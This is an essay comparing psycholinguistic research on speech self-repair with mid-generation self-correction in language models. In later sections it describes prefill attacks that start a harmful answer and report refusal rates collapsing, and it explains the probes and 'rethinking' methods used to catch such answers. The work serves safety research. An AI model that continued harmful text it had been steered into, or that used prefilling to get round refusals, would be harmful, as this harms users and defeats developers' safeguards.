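# Mid-generation self-correction in language models and what research on speech repair suggests about recovering from bad outputs

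## What a self-repair is, in speech and in generated text

In a self-repair, a speaker stops mid-utterance to correct something they have said. People do this constantly in unscripted talk. Someone giving directions says "left", stops, says "sorry, right" and goes on, and the listener usually follows without trouble. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have collected self-repairs for decades because they are one of the few places where we can hear speakers checking their own speech.

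Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce language piece by piece, and they also go wrong partway through. A model may get a fact wrong, slip in arithmetic, or begin an answer that could hurt someone and that its developers trained it not to give. Developers would like the model to stop and recover in such cases instead of continuing, and researchers now study how often models do this and how training could make it more common. Human speakers are a natural comparison, though it is unclear how much of the comparison holds.

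### The parts of a repair

Much of the vocabulary comes from Levelt's *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (1983), a study of Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. One speaker said, in English translation, "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue".

The speaker needed a colour but said a direction, "left". That wrong word is the reparandum, the stretch to be repaired. The original utterance is everything from the last sentence boundary to the point where speech breaks off: "Go from left again to". The speaker says three more syllables, "again to", between the mistake and the break. Levelt calls this distance the delay, which here is 3. The interruption is the moment when speech stops. An editing phase follows, filled here by "uh". A word used in this phase is an editing term (others are "sorry", "no" and "rather"), though the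 phase may contain only a pause.

The last part is the repair, "from pink again to blue". The speaker goes back to "from", one syllable before the reparandum, rather than starting with the corrected word. Levelt calls this retracing, and its span here is 1. Only "pink" replaces earlier material, and he calls it the alteration.

Many repairs in Levelt's sense replace something that was fine, and many are themselves wrong and need another repair. Later writers use "reparandum" more broadly than Levelt did. Heeman's *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers*, a thesis on processing repairs by computer, applies the word to the whole interval that the speaker replaces, including any words that are repeated unchanged. By that definition, the reparandum in Levelt's example would be the four words "from left again to", where Levelt counts only one.

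### Why speakers interrupt themselves

In an error repair, the speaker corrects a mistake, as in "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black". In an appropriateness repair, the speaker replaces correct wording with better wording. One of Levelt's speakers said "with a blue spot, a blue disc at the upper end". The first version was true, since a blue disc is a blue spot, but it was vaguer than the listener needed.

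A covert repair changes no words, as in "go to a red, red node". Researchers usually infer that the speaker caught a problem before saying it aloud. But an observer cannot tell what the problem was, and Levelt allowed that some covert repairs might be false alarms, where the speaker stopped though nothing was wrong.

Speakers also abandon an utterance entirely and start on something else. In one of the train-planning dialogues that Heeman analysed, a speaker says "I need to send" and then asks "how many boxcars can one engine take". Heeman calls this a fresh start. Conversation analysts have a similar category, "aborting", which *Same-turn self-repair* (Mostovaia and Pfeiffer, 2023) lists among ten operations that the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff identified in same-turn self-repairs.

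Abandonment deserves more attention here than its frequency in speech suggests (few of Levelt's repairs replace one message with another), because dropping a sentence is probably the closest human counterpart to recovering from a harmful answer. Speakers repair slips of the tongue far more often, but those repairs are probably a looser match. A speaker who says "red" for "black" needs to change only one word, because the plan behind the sentence is sound. Changing a word won't fix an answer that a model should not give at all, since the plan itself is wrong.

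### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the user's request and all the tokens of the answer so far, and from these it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | request, answer so far)

The system picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the answer, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Most chat services stream the answer, sending tokens to the reader's screen as the model produces them.

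Two features of this procedure matter for repair. First, the model ordinarily cannot delete a token once it has chosen it, and every later token depends on that choice. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, which sets out to make deletion possible, gives this as the reason corrections normally come after the fact in earlier methods. Second, nothing in the calculation records who wrote the answer so far. If somebody else supplies the first ten words, the model continues from them by the same procedure it would apply to its own.

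Developers train models to decline certain requests, typically by giving them examples of such requests paired with refusals and by rewarding refusals in further training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the effects of this training can concentrate near the first tokens of a response, and that once a model has started a harmful answer, its tendency to stay consistent with its own text helps keep the answer going.

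In a prefilled opening, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer and has the model continue. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the supplied words end with "it would be green because", and the model has to justify green. Programmers originally used prefills mainly to set an output format or skip a preamble. Researchers use them to begin an answer badly and then count how often the model changes course. Prefilling no longer works everywhere because, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject a request that ends in a partly written answer.

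*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model writes the first few words so that a reply appears at once, and a larger model continues. If the opening is unhelpful, the larger model is instructed to make a "human self-repair" pivot, using a bridging sentence of at most twelve words without explaining the mistake.

### Mid-generation self-correction

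Mid-generation self-correction happens when a model has already written something wrong or harmful, then changes course and continues acceptably within the same answer, without a new message from anyone. "Recovery" from a harmful answer may be a refusal, a corrected version or a restart. *Mid-Generation Self-Correction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a companion chatbot that used to invite users to go bowling. Its developer trained it to follow such remarks with "I'm sorry, I misspoke" and an explanation that it was an AI. The post proposes training models to correct themselves in the same way when their answers break their guidelines.

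McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, to explain how to calculate a probability while they altered its internal activity to push the text towards body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying, followed by "Wait, I made a mistake!" and a second attempt, this time about probability. A separate judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, because the second included an irrelevant law of optics. The answer contains all of Levelt's parts, with a very long reparandum and a retracing that goes back to the start of the answer.

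McKenzie and colleagues found no such restart in 7,892 answers generated without interference. The questions were easy and the models answered them well, so there was little to correct. The models were also fairly old, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns developers that this newer model comments on corrections to its earlier statements more than its predecessors did.

Several other things look like mid-generation self-correction and are easy to count as if they were.

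Refusing at the start is the simplest to set aside. A model that declines in its first sentence has produced nothing that needs repair.

Filtering differs from self-repair because a separate program does it and the model corrects nothing. A filter may withhold a finished answer or interrupt one partway through. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, for example, describes classifiers the company runs to monitor both what users send and what the model produces. These classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests.

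Revision in a later turn needs a prompt, such as a user writing "are you sure?" or a developer's script asking the model to criticise its draft and rewrite it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, reserve the term "mid-generation self-correction" for cases with no follow-up prompt and no second sample. Conversation analysts make a very similar distinction. Mostovaia and Pfeiffer define same-turn self-repair as repair that the speaker both starts and completes before anyone else has had a chance to take over.

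The closest parallel to repairing a harmful answer is correcting a calculation in private reasoning. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, in what Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* calls a thinking block, and they often reconsider repeatedly as they do so. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in worked mathematics, and every model they tested could correct some of them, sometimes with a "Wait" or "Hold on" and sometimes without comment. This evidence is relevant because models generate private reasoning and visible answers by the same token-by-token process. But an error that a model fixes in its private reasoning never becomes part of the answer. An arithmetic error also leaves the purpose of the answer intact, whereas a harmful answer has the wrong purpose.

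Editing terms such as "wait" are an unreliable sign of self-correction. Speakers often repair without one, as in "a blue spot, a blue disc", and a model can produce one without repairing anything. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) treats much of this apparent self-correction in models as a habit of style (epanorthosis is the rhetorical figure of correcting oneself for effect). When people asked GPT-5 for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, the model produced strings of "Wait, no, yes" along with assorted horses and sea creatures, as heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reported. Each correction was also wrong, much like Levelt's pile-ups of repairs, until the model suggested combining two existing emoji.

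Measured rates of self-correction depend heavily on how researchers define it. Jia and Mu took correct worked solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Sometimes the model followed the error to a wrong answer, and sometimes it wrote something like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". In other cases it continued as though the step had never been altered, which they call silent bypass. A second model classified the continuations, and rewording its instructions changed the share of silent bypass from 4.0% to 89.2% among the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error. Two human readers with a clear written definition agreed with each other on 97.4% of a sample, so the distinction is workable.

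By the definition above, silent bypass does not correct the altered step, because the wrong "7" remains in the text. A harmful answer is different because the most important thing is that the model stops producing harmful content, so a model that does this without comment has recovered.

### Two hard cases

When an answer ends mid-sentence without comment, the text alone does not show why. The model may have hit a length limit or produced the special token that marks the end of an answer, or an outside classifier may have cut it off, which is routine. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier stops a streamed answer, the software receiving it gets a "refusal" code, whereas a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. The code can therefore rule out some cases. If a classifier intervened, this was filtering. If the model ended the answer itself,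 it made only half a repair, because it interrupted itself but added nothing after the abandoned utterance. Stopping may well limit the damage, and a study should count it, but not as recovery, because the reader gets no sign that the words already on the screen were bad.

Explicitly withdrawing a bad output is better than saying nothing about it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, use "retraction" for a model's immediate admission that the answer it has just given is wrong, whether or not a right one follows. A retraction alone leaves a user who asked which politician was born in New York City without an answer. But it is a complete recovery when the model should have declined the request, because there was no right answer to give.

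Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe for a guest with a nut allergy. The model starts with ground almonds, remarks that almonds are unsuitable for people with nut allergies, and then gives baking instructions that still include the almonds. The remark sits where an editing term would, and it shows that the relevant fact was available to the model. But no alteration follows, so this is not self-correction, and the cake is as dangerous as before. If the recipe had switched to oats, it would have been an ordinary error repair.

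Adding a warning can be a repair, but only if the fault was that the warning was missing. If the recipe was for a guest with no allergies and its only fault was that it didn't mention the nuts for other people at the table, then adding the warning is an appropriateness repair.

### What might carry over from speakers to models

The same labels fit Levelt's speaker and the Llama answer about probability, but that doesn't show that the two repairs have the same cause. On Levelt's account, a speaker has a message in mind before speaking and can compare the words with it. Speech also takes time, and a listener hears each word as it is spoken. A model's answer advances in tokens, which a service can hold back before anyone reads them. Someone else may also have supplied the answer's opening words, which almost never happens to a person in mid-sentence.

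Findings about speakers may not carry over to models if they depend on features models lack. One example is the delay of three syllables between "left" and the "uh". If it occurs because speakers need time to hear and understand their own voices, there is no reason to expect the same delay in a model. But there is reason to expect it if any system that checks its output while still producing it will overshoot a little.

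## How speakers notice their own errors

The speaker who said "Go from left again to" and then stopped may have heard the mistake. People notice when somebody else says "left" where a colour belongs, and they hear their own speech too. But speakers also break off partway through a wrong word, sometimes after a single consonant, when they have heard hardly any of it. Most psycholinguists therefore think people check their speech both before and after saying it. They still disagree about how the early check works, more than forty years after Levelt proposed the best-known answer.

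### Levelt's perceptual loop

Levelt considered two ways speakers might notice their own errors. They might have access to the separate steps of producing speech and check each one, or they might have access only to the finished product and check it by ordinary comprehension, as they would check anyone else's speech. He preferred the second explanation, partly because people can already spot errors in other people's speech, so a theory that reuses this ability needs no extra machinery. Speakers also seem unable to observe intermediate steps such as retrieving a word, though they know what they mean and what comes out. Levelt admitted that the evidence was incomplete, and his critics have mostly attacked his preference for comprehension.

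His account, the perceptual loop theory, can be illustrated by one of his speakers, who said "to the ye-, to the orange node".

The speaker starts with a message, which is what they intend to express. Here, the message is roughly that the route goes straight on to the orange dot. It stays in working memory for a while, so it is available for checking.

Formulation turns the message into a plan for speaking. The speaker selects words with suitable meanings, arranges them grammatically, retrieves their sounds and creates a string of instructions for the mouth. Levelt equates this string with inner speech, the words we can "hear" in our heads without saying them. In the example, the message contained the idea of orange, but formulation produced "yellow". Articulation then began to turn the plan into sound, and "ye-" came out.

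Meanwhile, the comprehension system processes the speaker's own words just as it would a stranger's. It processes inner speech through the inner loop, and speech the speaker has said aloud and heard through the outer loop. In both cases, a monitor compares the resulting meaning with the message, and here it detects a mismatch between yellow and orange.

The monitor also checks the words against standards of production, such as grammar, pronunciation and loudness, and checks whether the message suits the context. A speaker who says "from there you go left" may realise that the listener can't tell which dot "there" is, and change "from there" to "from the green node". If a mismatch is large enough, an alarm reaches working memory, and the speaker becomes aware of the trouble and can respond, whether by talking a little louder or by halting and starting again.

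A monitor of this kind can catch a correct Dutch word that isn't what the speaker meant, but comparing words with the message can't reveal an error that is already in the message. A speaker who mistook the orange dot for a yellow one would say "yellow", hear "yellow" and find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the speaker would have to re-examine the message. Levelt allows for this, and one of the questions his speakers can ask themselves is "Do I want to say this now?" But only 10 of the 959 repairs he studied replaced one message with another.

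### How many errors speakers catch

Those 959 repairs came from 53 speakers, who each described 53 patterns, or 2,809 descriptions in all. That is about one repair for every three descriptions, though individual speakers made anywhere from 1 to 49. Of the repairs, 42% were error repairs, 30% were appropriateness repairs and 25% were covert repairs.

A count of repairs leaves out the errors that speakers missed, so Levelt compared every colour name in the descriptions with the pattern. Speakers had corrected 218 wrong colour names and left 254 uncorrected. They repaired 46% of their colour errors, even though the descriptions were meant to let a listener draw the pattern.

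How often speakers repaired an error depended heavily on where in the phrase it fell. When the colour name came last in its phrase, speakers repaired 57% of errors. When more of the phrase followed, the rate fell as low as about 15%. Levelt concluded that speakers pay more attention to their own speech towards the end of a phrase.

Repairs are probably linked to phrase endings because noticing an error depends on phrase structure, not because speakers notice trouble at once and finish the phrase before stopping. Levelt tested the second explanation using the points at which speakers broke off. If speakers were finishing phrases after noticing an error, stops that came some syllables after the reparandum should fall at phrase boundaries more often than stops that came right after it. Instead, 66% of the delayed stops and 74% of the immediate ones fell at phrase boundaries, compared with 58%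 of matching points in utterances from the same descriptions.

The 46% needs some care. It is a repair rate, and a speaker may notice a wrong colour and not bother to fix it, or may have misseen the dot in the first place. The low end of the range also rests on few cases, because 329 of the 472 errors were at the ends of phrases. Still, other collections give figures in the same region for wrong words. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, cite analyses of a collection from 1908 in which speakers corrected 50–63% of word errors and 70–80% of sound errors. (The collector, Meringer, wrote his examples down from memory, so these figures are not exact either.)

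Levelt's colour errors seem to have arisen because several colour words were competing for the same slot. The most common error was "orange" for pink, and between a third and more than half of the errors involved similar colours. In 28 of the 187 cases where he could check, the wrong word was the colour the speaker needed next, compared with about 19 expected by chance.

### Evidence that checking starts before speech

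One of Levelt's speakers got as far as the "v-" of "vertical" before changing to "horizontal". Hearing is too slow to explain an interruption like this. Gauvin and Hartsuiker estimate that hearing an error, recognising it and stopping takes 350–400 milliseconds, while many interruptions come about 140 milliseconds after the error begins.

Another approach is to stop speakers from hearing themselves. Lackner and Tuller had people make speech errors with and without loud noise masking their voices. If speakers relied only on the outer loop, they should have missed nearly all their errors in the noise. They still detected 84% of errors in the place of articulation, such as "d" for "g", compared with 92% without noise. But their detection of voicing errors, such as "d" for "t", fell from 72% to 19%.

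Speakers also detected errors faster in the noise. Levelt (1992), in *The Perceptual Loop Theory Not Disconfirmed*, took this as support for two loops, since noise leaves only the inner loop, which is shorter. He explained the voicing result by arguing that voiced and voiceless consonants sound very different aloud, so noise removes a large clue, whereas in inner speech the two sorts of error may be equally noticeable. The psychologist Donald MacKay had objected that people might have been faster in noise because they were being less careful, and Levelt's reply did not rule this out.

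Noise creates other difficulties. Speakers can still feel their tongue and lips moving, and some sound reaches the ear through bone. Feeling where the tongue touches may be enough to notice saying "d" instead of "g". Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, adds that people speak louder and more slowly in noise, so noise changes how they speak as well as what they hear. Silent speech avoids these problems, but nobody can check whether a silent error really happened. According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker, Postma and Noordanus found that people reported as many errors when they recited silently as when they mouthed the words or spoke in noise, and more when they could hear themselves normally.

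The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Motley, Camden and Baars in which people almost said something rude. The procedure provokes speakers into swapping the first sounds of two words. Participants saw a series of word pairs beginning with, for example, "k" and "t", and then had to read aloud a pair with those sounds in the opposite order, such as "tool kits". They sometimes swapped the sounds, which turns "tool kits" into a vulgar phrase but "tool carts" into a harmless one.

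Participants made fewer of the vulgar slips than the harmless ones. Yet the researchers recorded a larger galvanic skin response (a change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies emotional arousal) on trials that could produce a vulgar slip, even when the participant read the pair correctly. The printed words were inoffensive, so something about the unspoken slip must have caused the arousal. The natural interpretation is that participants formed the slip internally, detected it and held it back.

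This is good evidence that speakers check their words before saying them, and it suggests that the check is stricter when a slip would be more embarrassing. Slips with no taboo content provide similar evidence. They form real words more often than expected by chance, as if speakers were filtering out nonsense. This tendency disappears when the experiment is full of nonsense words, so speakers apparently adjust their standards to the situation.

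The vulgar phrase in the taboo experiments was both unacceptable and unintended, though, so the experiments don't show that people would catch an unacceptable remark they had planned. This is an important limit when applying the results to harmful answers.

They also don't show that speakers use comprehension to catch their errors. A speaker could hold back a slip on "tool kits" without listening to inner speech if the production system gave some other sign of trouble.

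### Conflict between competing words

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed in 2011 that close competition between words can warn a speaker of a likely error. When someone sees a cat and prepares to name it, the cat's features activate the word "cat". They also partly activate "dog", because cats and dogs share features. In their computer model, each word's activation is a number, and the model outputs the word with the highest number. Usually "cat" is far ahead. When "dog" is close behind or slightly ahead, an error is much more likely.

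Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, compute conflict from the two most active words at the moment of choice:

conflict = ln(1 / |A(cat) − A(dog)|)

Here A is a word's activation and ln is the natural logarithm. The smaller the gap between the words, the higher the conflict. The monitor raises an alarm when conflict exceeds a criterion, and one criterion they used was 4.25, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.014. With some invented activations for a speaker who means "cat":

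| Situation | A(cat) | A(dog) | Word spoken | Conflict | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" clearly ahead | 0.060 | 0.020 | cat | 3.2 | no |
| Nearly level | 0.041 | 0.046 | dog | 5.3 | yes |
| "Dog" clearly ahead | 0.020 | 0.060 | dog | 3.2 | no |

The calculation doesn't use the fact that "cat" is the right answer. Nozari compares this to a smoke detector, which signals a probable fire from the level of smoke alone. As the last row shows, the monitor misses a wrong word that wins easily, because that word produces no more conflict than a right one.

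Detecting an error doesn't supply the correct word. In Burgess and Nozari's simulation, the model produces a word at step 20 but keeps processing until step 25, and if a different word is then in the lead, it replaces the first. With the criterion at 4.25, the model repaired 62% of its errors and wrongly changed only 0.7% of its correct words. The important result is that it could repair that many errors while wrongly changing so few correct words. The 62% itself isn't evidence for the theory, because Burgess and Nozari picked the criterion to match human repair rates. Nooteboom and Quené also trace repairs to words that were competing during preparation, but they say these competitors fade with time and so are less available when the speaker catches an error late.

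Much of the support for the theory comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage. Nozari (2011), in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?*, found that how well patients detected their own errors was closely related to how well they produced words, but not significantly to how well they understood them. A monitor inside the production system should produce this pattern, because conflict helps identify errors only if the right word usually wins clearly, and in a badly damaged system even correct words involve a lot of conflict. Later studies of 62 children and of 20 people speaking their second language also found the expected relation.

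Some patients also reject a word they have just said without being able to offer another. Nozari reports that such rejections made up 38% of responses to word-meaning errors in one study, compared with 8% for sound errors. These rejections are hard to explain if speakers always notice errors by comparing what they said with a known target. They are easier to explain if speakers can detect that something is wrong without knowing the correct word.

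However, conflict can't explain how speakers detect the need for many of Levelt's appropriateness repairs. A speaker who replaces "there" with "the green node" may have chosen "there" without hesitation, but the listener won't understand it, and the speaker has to consider the listener to notice this. Nozari accepts this and attributes detection in such cases to comprehension.

### Predicting the outcome of speaking

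A third proposal comes from research on movement. When you reach for a cup, your brain appears to use the command it has just sent and its experience of similar movements to predict where your hand will end up. Researchers call the mechanism that makes this prediction a forward model. Pickering and Garrod (2014), in *Self-, other-, and joint monitoring using forward models*, give the example of a hand that should finish 30 degrees to the left but finishes at 31. The system uses the one-degree difference to correct the movement or improve the next one.

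They argue that speaking works the same way, for meaning and grammar as well as sound. In "to the ye-, to the orange node", the speaker intends to say "orange" and predicts, among other things, its opening vowel. But formulation produces speech that begins with a "y". The speaker compares the two, finds a large discrepancy and starts again. A small discrepancy would lead only to an adjustment. The comparison can be quick because the prediction and the speech are already in the same form, so the speaker doesn't need to work out what "ye-" means.

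There is good evidence of something like this for the sound of speech. Tourville and colleagues had people read single words aloud and altered the voice they heard, shifting one of the frequencies that distinguish vowels. Speakers moved their own pronunciation the opposite way, in some cases within about 100 milliseconds. *Individual differences in speech monitoring* (2026) started from forward models and examined people who heard their own voices with a delay, which makes fluent speech difficult. Those who coped better had stronger brain connections that combine hearing with bodily sensation. This fits the idea that speakers check their speech by feeling their mouths move as well as by listening.

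Extending the idea to words and meanings is harder because the comparison needs two separate representations. These clearly exist for speech sounds, since the brain represents how to make a sound separately from how it feels and what it sounds like. But Nozari knows of no evidence for two sets of words, one for producing and one for perceiving. Gauvin and Hartsuiker also point out a trade-off, since a prediction must be rough enough to arrive early but detailed enough to expose the error. And if the brain can quickly predict the right word in detail, it is unclear why it goes on to produce the wrong one.

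The linguist and neuroscientist Gregory Hickok proposes a narrower version, limited to syllables and speech sounds. Planning a word activates both its expected sound and the movements for making it, and the right movements switch off the expectation. If the speaker has picked the wrong movements, the expectation stays active, and that activity is the error signal. This could happen before the speaker makes any sound, but it wouldn't catch "yellow" said for "orange" if the speaker had chosen the wrong word and planned its sounds correctly.

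### Which theory fits the evidence?

The theories seem to differ on which errors speakers should notice first. Pickering and Garrod expect speakers to notice wrong meanings before wrong sounds, because speakers settle the meaning earlier. An inner listener would work in the opposite direction, from sound to meaning. But Levelt had already rejected this sort of argument in 1992, because listeners can detect a whole syllable faster than a single sound within it, so an inner listener needn't notice the smallest units first.

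Bilingual speakers seem to offer a sharper test of whether people detect their errors through conflict between competing words or through comprehension. In *Bilingual language interference initiates error detection*, Declerck, Lemhofer and Grainger measured how often bilinguals corrected themselves after saying a word from the wrong language. Switching languages increases the competition between words, so they reasoned that a conflict monitor should do better after a switch. Switching also makes comprehension harder, so a comprehension monitor should do worse. They concluded in favor of the conflict monitor.

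That prediction is open to question. *Testing a conflict-based theory of self-monitoring for speech errors* starts from the same theory but reasons that more conflict overall should make errors harder to tell from correct words. In an experiment with cartoon clips, people made more errors on the second of two related nouns and also repaired a larger share of them. In Burgess and Nozari's own simulation, the basic conflict model repaired a slightly smaller share on the second noun, 59% against 62%. To match the human result, they had to add a loop that increases attention to the intended word when conflict has been high. A higher repair rate under interference therefore supports conflict-based monitoring combined with a second mechanism that responds to conflict.

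There may also be a limit to how much speakers can monitor. In *Language switches can be monitored but not fully controlled* (2026), researchers tracked the eyes of bilinguals reading mixed-language text aloud. The readers had most trouble with switches to short English grammatical words. They looked back at about 40% of those they read correctly, roughly twice the rate for other switches, and mostly before starting to say the word. They seem to have been checking in advance, mainly where errors were likely. But an earlier study with many more switches had pointed the other way, and the researchers suggest that monitoring may break down when there is too much to monitor.

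The strongest evidence against the perceptual loop, the theory that people check their own speech by understanding it, comes from patients. If the theory were right, someone who can't understand speech shouldn't be able to correct their own. Yet one woman with normal hearing who could understand almost no speech corrected many of her sound errors, although she ignored her errors of meaning. Other patients understand speech well and notice other people's errors but not their own.

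Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, argues that the theory is compatible with this. In his version, the production system sends planned words directly to the comprehension system, and another process compares the words the speaker selected with the words the comprehension system recognised. Listening to someone else involves neither that direct connection nor that comparison, so damage to either could impair self-monitoring and leave understanding intact. Damage to the pathway from the ears to the comprehension system could impair understanding of other people's speech and leave self-monitoring intact.

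Roelofs also answers the objection that speakers should hear everything twice if their comprehension system receives inner speech and then, up to half a second later, the same words aloud. Levelt (2001) recalls that the 1989 version of his theory treated inner speech as detailed instructions for pronunciation. But Roelofs relies on a later version, in which the inner loop carries only a word's speech sounds, syllables and stress, without phonetic detail, and he sees no reason why that should produce an echo.

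His best positive evidence is an experiment with silent naming. Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt showed people a picture and asked them to press a button if its name contained a certain sound. How quickly they responded depended on how far the sound was from the point at which the name becomes different from every other word in the language. That point matters when people recognise spoken words, but it had no effect when participants named the pictures aloud. So people seem to "listen" to inner speech, at least when they are silent and looking for a sound. It is less certain that they do so while talking. In another experiment, people searched inner speech while counting aloud, and the pattern of results held. Roelofs takes this as evidence that people also listen to inner speech while talking. Nozari points out that counting slowed the detection of a first sound by 62 milliseconds on average,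 even though counting is among the least demanding kinds of speech.

Nozari's main reply is that Roelofs is no longer defending a comprehension theory. She takes such a theory to involve deliberate, conscious interpretation of one's own words, as Levelt described it, and offers evidence that people can correct errors without it. Her group asked people typing single words whether they had just made a mistake, and the typists were unaware of any error in 10–20% of the cases they had corrected. In *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020), Roelofs answered that the theory is defined by its use of the comprehension system, not by conscious deliberation.

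This part of the dispute is largely about a label. If typing is a fair guide to speech, the typing result seems to count against Levelt's original claim that an alarm makes the speaker aware of the trouble, but it doesn't rule out a comprehension system that detects errors unconsciously. Roelofs has made his theory harder to test, though, because with a separate comparison process it can fit nearly any combination of good and poor abilities in a patient. The most difficult finding for his theory is Nozari's report that a patient's detection of meaning errors depends on the strength of the connections between meanings and words, and not on comprehension or the connections between words and sounds. A monitor with access only to the end product shouldn't show that pattern.

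Gauvin and Hartsuiker conclude that the evidence is against the original perceptual loop, but they keep a role for perception. They propose two parallel networks, one for producing words and one for perceiving them, with links between matching items. Each network detects problems from conflict among its own words or sounds, so damage to one needn't disable the other. Preparing to say "cat" also activates "cat" in the perception network, where it acts as a prediction of what the speaker is about to hear. When conflict is high, a burst of arousal strengthens the active items and helps the right one be selected, so the model explains repair as well as detection. It combines elements of each competing model, but it requires words to be represented twice, and Nozari finds no evidence for this duplication.

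Nozari is probably right to doubt that a single mechanism could handle all self-monitoring. Forward models are a convincing account of how speakers control sounds, and conflict is a convincing account of how they notice slips between competing words. *Unraveling the mystery of stuttering* (2026), a review, already describes self-monitoring as a combination of the two. Neither would stop a speaker who is fluently and confidently saying something they shouldn't. The words face little competition and come out as planned, so there is little conflict and no discrepancy. The speaker has to understand what the sentence means and compare it with an aim or a standard to notice the problem, which is the slow, attentive checking that Levelt described.

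## Whether language models have anything like the inner and outer loops

A language model could check its own answers in the attentive way that Levelt described only if four things are true:

1. The model takes in its own output.
2. Its internal activity carries information about harm, before or while it writes.
3. It has something to compare its output with, as a speaker has an intention.
4. A mismatch can change what it writes next.

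Models certainly process their own output, and there is good evidence that their internal activity differs between harmful and harmless text. It is less clear what they compare the text with, and they only sometimes act on a mismatch.

In a model, the outer loop would be a check that depends on reading tokens the system has already chosen. The inner loop would be a check on the activity leading up to a token, before the system chooses it. Lindsey (2026) makes a very similar distinction in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counting a model's report about its internal state as introspection only if the model couldn't have worked it out by reading its own output.

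### Reading its own words

Every token of an answer becomes input to the next step, so a model always has the text that an outer loop would check. It receives every token exactly, whereas a speaker may mishear their own voice or forget the exact words. But a model can still take in a wrong word and continue from it without checking it.

Models trained as chat assistants do at least respond differently to their own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about each next token, using entropy:

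H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability the model gives to each. Entropy is near zero when one token gets almost all the probability. Five chat models processed answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some from the other four, and each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and largest in those with about 70 billion. The version of Llama-3.1-70B without assistant training showed no difference.

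Surprise is part of the explanation. A model's surprise at a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token. When the researchers added a token that was more surprising than the model's own predictions implied, the model's uncertainty about the following token rose roughly in proportion. Raising or lowering the internal activity that represents surprise had the same effect, so the model responds to surprise as well as recording it. This is a little like the comparison in a forward model, but surprise doesn't reliably identify bad tokens, since the model may give an acceptable token a low probability or a harmful one a high probability.

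### Information about harm

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models carry information about harm while they write. The researchers first tested how often models refuse a standard set of harmful requests. Models refused almost 100% of the time when they wrote the whole answer themselves, but less than 10% of the time when the researchers supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, continued to refuse after longer openings, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens.

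The researchers looked for stock phrases such as "I cannot" in the next 50 tokens. They would have missed a model that switched to harmless content without using one, though this probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

They then looked for signs that the models could still tell the text was harmful. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which a few special tokens mark the start of the model's turn. These header tokens normally appear once, just before the answer. The researchers inserted them again in the middle of an answer and recorded the model's activations (the numbers its network computes) at one of them. They used these numbers to train a probe, a simple classifier of the form

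P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The training set had 600,000 examples, sampled every 25 tokens from about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful answers. On new text, the probe was right more than 99.5% of the time in models from several developers, whereas always guessing "harmless" would have been right about 67% of the time.

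A probe on the last token the model had written did consistently worse. In maps of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the harmful and harmless cases moved apart at the header as the answer got longer, but became more mixed at the last written token. Inserting an ordinary newline instead of the header also gave a weaker signal.

Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse at the start of an answer, so evidence about harm accumulates at the header. The last written token is probably a poor place to look for this evidence because its activations mainly serve to choose the next word. In one example from Google's Gemma 2, features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful passage and became active when the header appeared.

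There are two ways to use this signal. The "rethinking" version, which needs no training, pauses at regular intervals, makes a temporary copy of the answer, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the answer. The "linear probe" version also adds the header, but it reads the activations instead of generating more text, and stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

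Both worked well on Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of harmful text. Without either, the model refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Rethinking raised this to 79–94%, and the probe stopped 99.7–100% of the model's answers. Rethinking also raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%. Across eight sets of harmless questions, the probe wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of Gemma's answers.

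Rethinking works only if the model tends to refuse when it starts over, and it did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training. The probe was still almost perfect on that model, so the model had information about harm that its output didn't reflect, even on a second attempt. After 1,000 steps of further training unrelated to safety, the probe still caught more than 99% of answers with a 100-token harmful opening.

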